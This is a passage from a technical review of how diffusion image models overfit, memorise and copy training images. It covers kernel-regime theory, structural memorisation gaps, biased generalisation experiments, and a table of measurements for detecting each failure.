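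Urfin and colleagues trace the difference from supervised learning to the number of noise vectors that training adds to each image. In a random features model with one fixed noise vector per image, the largest networks had the lowest test loss, as in ordinary regression. Their test loss was higher with several noise vectors, and visibly so already with two. Several noisy versions of an image show where the original lies, so a network that fits them all comes close to the empirical score. Standard training on CIFAR-10 uses about 2,000 noise vectors per image. Large networks were still worth using with regularisation, because a large U-Net stopped early had a lower test loss than any small one trained to the end.

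*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* calculates how much this overfitting lowers the training loss. As in flow matching, the population score's training loss exceeds the minimum by its mean squared distance from the empirical score. For data in well-separated groups, this distance is at least of order $d/\sigma^2$ at low noise, unless $N$ is exponentially large in $d$. With the usual weighting $\lambda=\sigma^2$, this lower bound becomes a constant per coordinate, so the gain from memorising does not vanish as the noise falls.

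The same paper compares how large a network suffices for each score. For the empirical score, it constructs a network whose size grows in proportion to $N$. For the population score, the size does not depend on $N$ but grows like $\varepsilon^{-d/2\beta}$, where $\varepsilon$ sets the accuracy and $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the density. The paper calls this second network compact, which is reasonable in low dimensions. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\beta=2$, the factor is about 316 in ten dimensions, but $10^{768}$ for CIFAR-10 images. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a network much smaller than the dataset cannot memorise it.

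An experiment based on this theory reduced copying modestly. The researchers trained a transformer on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, removed the 20% of attention heads that mattered least at low noise, and trained it a little further. The share of copies fell from 74% to 69%, and the FID stayed about the same. Removing heads at random reduced copying slightly more, to 67%, but worsened the FID.

### A wide network that overfits without copying

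An inaccurate score need not produce copies, because the sampler evaluates it only along its own trajectory. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues work out an example in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*. They study the lazy regime, in which a network is so wide that its parameters barely move during training. Such a network behaves like a kernel method, whose output is a weighted sum of similarities between the input and the noised training images. The similarity of $x$ and $x'$ is

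$$K(x,x')=h\!\left(\frac{\langle x,x'\rangle}{d}\right)$$

for a fixed function $h$. The data have mean zero, the noise schedule is variance-preserving, and the number of images $N$ grows in proportion to the dimension $d$.

In high dimensions, unrelated images are nearly orthogonal. If each coordinate has variance 1, the normalised inner product $\langle x,x'\rangle/d$ of two unrelated noisy images is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10. For two noisy versions of the same training image, it is about $m^2$, which is 0.75 at $\sigma=0.5$. For one of the functions used, $h(a)=a+a^4/12$, the nonlinear term is about $10^{-8}$ for the unrelated images and 0.026 for the two versions of one image. The network therefore learns a linear function of the input plus a narrow bump around each training image.

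A linear function with bumps is enough to fit the training data. For $x=m\,x^{(n)}+\sigma\eta$, the network should output $-\eta$. The linear function $-x/\sigma$ gives

$$-\frac{x}{\sigma}=-\eta-\frac m\sigma\,x^{(n)} .$$

Its error is the same for every noisy version of $x^{(n)}$, so a bump of height $\frac m\sigma x^{(n)}$ removes the error. The resulting denoiser returns $x^{(n)}$ for noisy versions of that image and zero, the mean of the data, for almost every other input. For those other inputs, the empirical denoiser at low noise would return the nearest training image.

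Training at a fixed noise level has three phases. In the table, $\gamma^2$ is the average variance of a coordinate, and the error is the denoiser's mean squared error per coordinate.

| Phase | Training time | Output for an unseen noisy image | Error on unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | proportional to $d$ | a linear estimate of the clean image | falls to its minimum, then rises |
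| Overfitting | a higher power of $d$ | the mean of the data | $\gamma^2$ |
| Memorisation | longer than any power of $d$ | a training image | $2\gamma^2$ |

In the first phase, the network learns the covariance of the training data, starting with the directions of largest variance. At its best, the network is a linear filter much like the Wiener filter. Further training lowers the training loss by enlarging the bumps, and the linear part changes to $-x/\sigma$, the exact score of pure noise, which no longer depends on the covariance. In the second phase, the training loss is close to zero, but the network gives no useful estimate for an unseen image. The network approaches the empirical score only in the third phase. The error doubles because the nearest training image is almost orthogonal to the true one, so the squared distance between them is roughly the sum of their squared lengths.

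The bumps hardly affect the samples because the sampler almost never encounters them. It starts from noise that is nearly orthogonal to every training image, and Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove that if it uses only the linear part of the score, it stays nearly orthogonal to all of them throughout. The bumps matter only where the normalised inner product with a training image is much larger, so including them hardly changes the trajectories. The proof applies to a sampler that stops at a small positive noise level, and to training times up to nearly $d^{7/6}$, which include the start of the overfitting phase. The researchers expect the result to hold for longer training too.

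A linear sampling equation turns Gaussian noise into Gaussian samples. This network can therefore learn the covariance of photographs but none of the structure that distinguishes them from Gaussian noise with the same covariance, even though its kernel could represent the empirical score. If training continues into the overfitting phase at every noise level, the samples lose the covariance as well. Their formula for the variance of the samples then gives $\sigma^2$ at noise level $\sigma$, so all samples shrink towards the mean of the data as $\sigma$ decreases. Such a model has nearly zero training loss but generates the wrong distribution, without copying any training data.

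Even for Gaussian data, the lowest test loss does not always give the best samples. In an experiment with 800 training points in 720 dimensions, Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues compared three rules for how long to train at each noise level. One rule minimised the test loss at every level, but another gave a slightly smaller KL divergence when sampling stopped early.

Unlike this model, image generators use one network for all noise levels and layers that exploit the structure of images, and their samples are far from Gaussian. The theory proves that overfitting and copying can occur separately, but it can't explain how a trained image generator makes new photographs.

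### Structural memorisation in image models

Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, look for overfitting in standard image models trained on CIFAR and ImageNet. They add the same amount of noise to training images and unseen validation images, and compare how well a model reconstructs them:

$$G(\sigma)=\frac{E_{\text{unseen}}(\sigma)}{E_{\text{seen}}(\sigma)}-1 .$$

Here $E_{\text{seen}}$ and $E_{\text{unseen}}$ are the mean squared errors on the training and validation images. A value of 0.2 means that the error on unseen images is 20% higher. Kaiser and Kollmann use the term "structural memorisation" for any systematic difference between a model's behaviour on training images and on unseen images, whether or not its samples are copies.

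The gap grew with training time and model size, and was larger for smaller datasets. With enough training, the error on validation images rose while the error on training images kept falling. These models had overfitted, although Gu and colleagues had found no copies among the samples from a standard model trained on all of CIFAR-10.

The gap was largest at intermediate noise levels. To explain this, Kaiser and Kollmann place training and validation points alternately on a circle and use the exact denoiser for the training points blurred by an amount $\delta$. For both sets, this denoiser returns the mean at high noise and returns its input almost unchanged when the noise is much weaker than the blur. Between these extremes, it pulls noisy points towards training points, which reduces the error on the training set but increases it on the validation set. In the lazy theory, the rise in test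 loss is instead worst at the lowest noise levels, so image networks seem to overfit differently from the very wide networks that theory describes.

During sampling, the model receives inputs other than noised photographs, so Kaiser and Kollmann also measured structural memorisation there. At intermediate steps, they used DINOv2 features to compare the model's prediction of the final image with its 20 nearest training images and 20 nearest validation images of the same class. The predictions were more similar to the training images, and this gap grew with training time and model size. Their similarity to the validation images did not fall, however, so the samples could improve while depending more on the training set. Kaiser and Kollmann leave open how this gap relates to copying in the finished images.

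### Samples that lie too close to the training data

*Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar preference while the test loss is still improving. The paper calls generalisation biased if samples lie closer to the training images than new draws from the population would, even if they do not look like copies of any one image.

They trained 15 U-Nets on sets of 1,024 greyscale portraits, then paired networks whose training sets did not overlap and generated images from the same starting noise. During training, each pair's images became more alike at first, but began to diverge well before the test loss reached its minimum. By that minimum, the images could differ clearly and share features with their nearest training portraits. Under the one-third rule, fewer than one sample in 1,000 counted as a copy. This refines the earlier result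 of Favero and colleagues, whose two networks generated nearly identical faces until the memorisation time.

Two networks can produce different outputs even if neither is biased towards its training data, so Garnier-Brun and colleagues tested for this bias more directly. They gave both networks noisy portraits, some of which came from one network's training set. Before the turning point, the networks' outputs differed by the same amount on training portraits as on unseen ones. Afterwards, the two amounts were no longer equal, so the networks had begun to respond differently to their own training images.

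To find the cause, they used artificial sequences of 16 symbols generated by a four-level tree of rules. For such data, one can compute the exact population denoiser and coarser versions that ignore the longest-range rules. The network learned the rules from short-range to long-range. With 12,000 training sequences, it learned three levels in nearly the same way whichever sequences it had seen. The data were too few to determine the fourth level, so the network approximated it from its particular training sequences. This approximation was still better than ignoring the fourth level, so the test loss fell while the bias grew. The biased phase was longer with 5,000 sequences and almost absent with 70,000.

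Models without a neural network can also be biased. Garnier-Brun and colleagues tested a formula that places probability around each training sequence, with one parameter controlling how tightly the probability is concentrated. At the parameter value with the lowest test loss, the samples were still too close to the training data. A kernel density estimate, whose samples are blurred copies of the training data, can behave the same way.

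Stopping training at the lowest test loss may therefore be too late for private data. The experiments used small networks and at most 70,000 training examples, and the bias shrank as the training set grew, so the results don't show how large the bias would be in a large commercial model.

### The surface comes before the density

A model can also learn which images are possible before it learns how common they are. *When Scores Learn Geometry* (2025) derives this for data on a low-dimensional surface. At low noise, the log-density of the noised data near the surface is approximately

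$$\log p(x,t)\approx-\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log q(x)+\text{constant},$$

where $\mathrm{dist}(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the surface and $q(x)$ is the density of the data at the nearest point on it. The first term contains the position of the surface and grows like $1/\sigma^2$, while the second contains the density and stays the same size. At $\sigma=0.01$, moving 0.1 away from the surface lowers the log-density by 50, whereas doubling the density on the surface raises it by only 0.69.

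A network whose error is small compared with the first term can therefore still get the second term badly wrong. Its samples would lie on the surface, and so look like real images, but some kinds of image would appear too often. *When Scores Learn Geometry* concludes that a model has to recover the surface before it can learn anything about the density. Marion and Wu cite such results as a possible reason why networks learn the structure of the data before they begin to memorise.

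The comparison holds only at low noise. Sampling determines whether an image shows a panda or a seashore much earlier, at the speciation time, so a score that is accurate at that noise level can still produce the right share of each. The argument is more worrying for variation within a class, which sampling determines later, at lower noise.

### Detecting each failure

The table lists measurements that can reveal each problem and others that can miss it.

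| Problem | Can reveal it | Can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Near-exact copies | Distances to the nearest training images, compared with held-out images | FID |
| Samples too close to the training data | The same distances for all samples; two models trained on separate data | The one-third rule, test loss |
| Overfitting | Training and validation loss at each noise level | Counts of copies, FID |
| Wrong proportions | Counts of each kind of image, compared with real data | Counts of copies, test loss |

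A loss averaged over all noise levels can hide overfitting that occurs at only some of them. Likewise, the average distance from generated images to the training images can hide a few exact copies.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues also test their model by adding noise partway to a real example, having the model denoise it, and checking how often the original returns. At the lowest test loss, their network recovered training sequences more often than unseen ones. Sequences from the tree have an exact denoiser for comparison, but the test also works for photographs if the unseen ones come from the same source as the training images.

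Measures of sample quality can mislead when a model copies. Precision is the share of generated images that lie in the region of feature space occupied by real images, and recall is the share of real images that lie in the region occupied by generated ones. *Provable Separations* reports that precision fell from 0.39 to 0.33 and recall rose from 0.08 to 0.12 after attention heads were removed. The paper points out that copying can inflate precision, since a copy of a real image always lies among real images. Marion and Wu add that a rising test loss can reveal memorisation but is a poor guide to how good the pictures look. For example, classifier-free guidance makes pictures look better but makes the model's distribution fit real data less well.

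Comparing two models trained on separate data takes the most compute of these tests, because a developer has to train twice. If each model gets only half of the data, both also memorise sooner than the model the developer wants to release. Other researchers can't run this test on a finished model. If the training images are private, they can still compare the model's output with other photographs, but they can't measure its distance to the training set or the gap between the model's training and validation losses.
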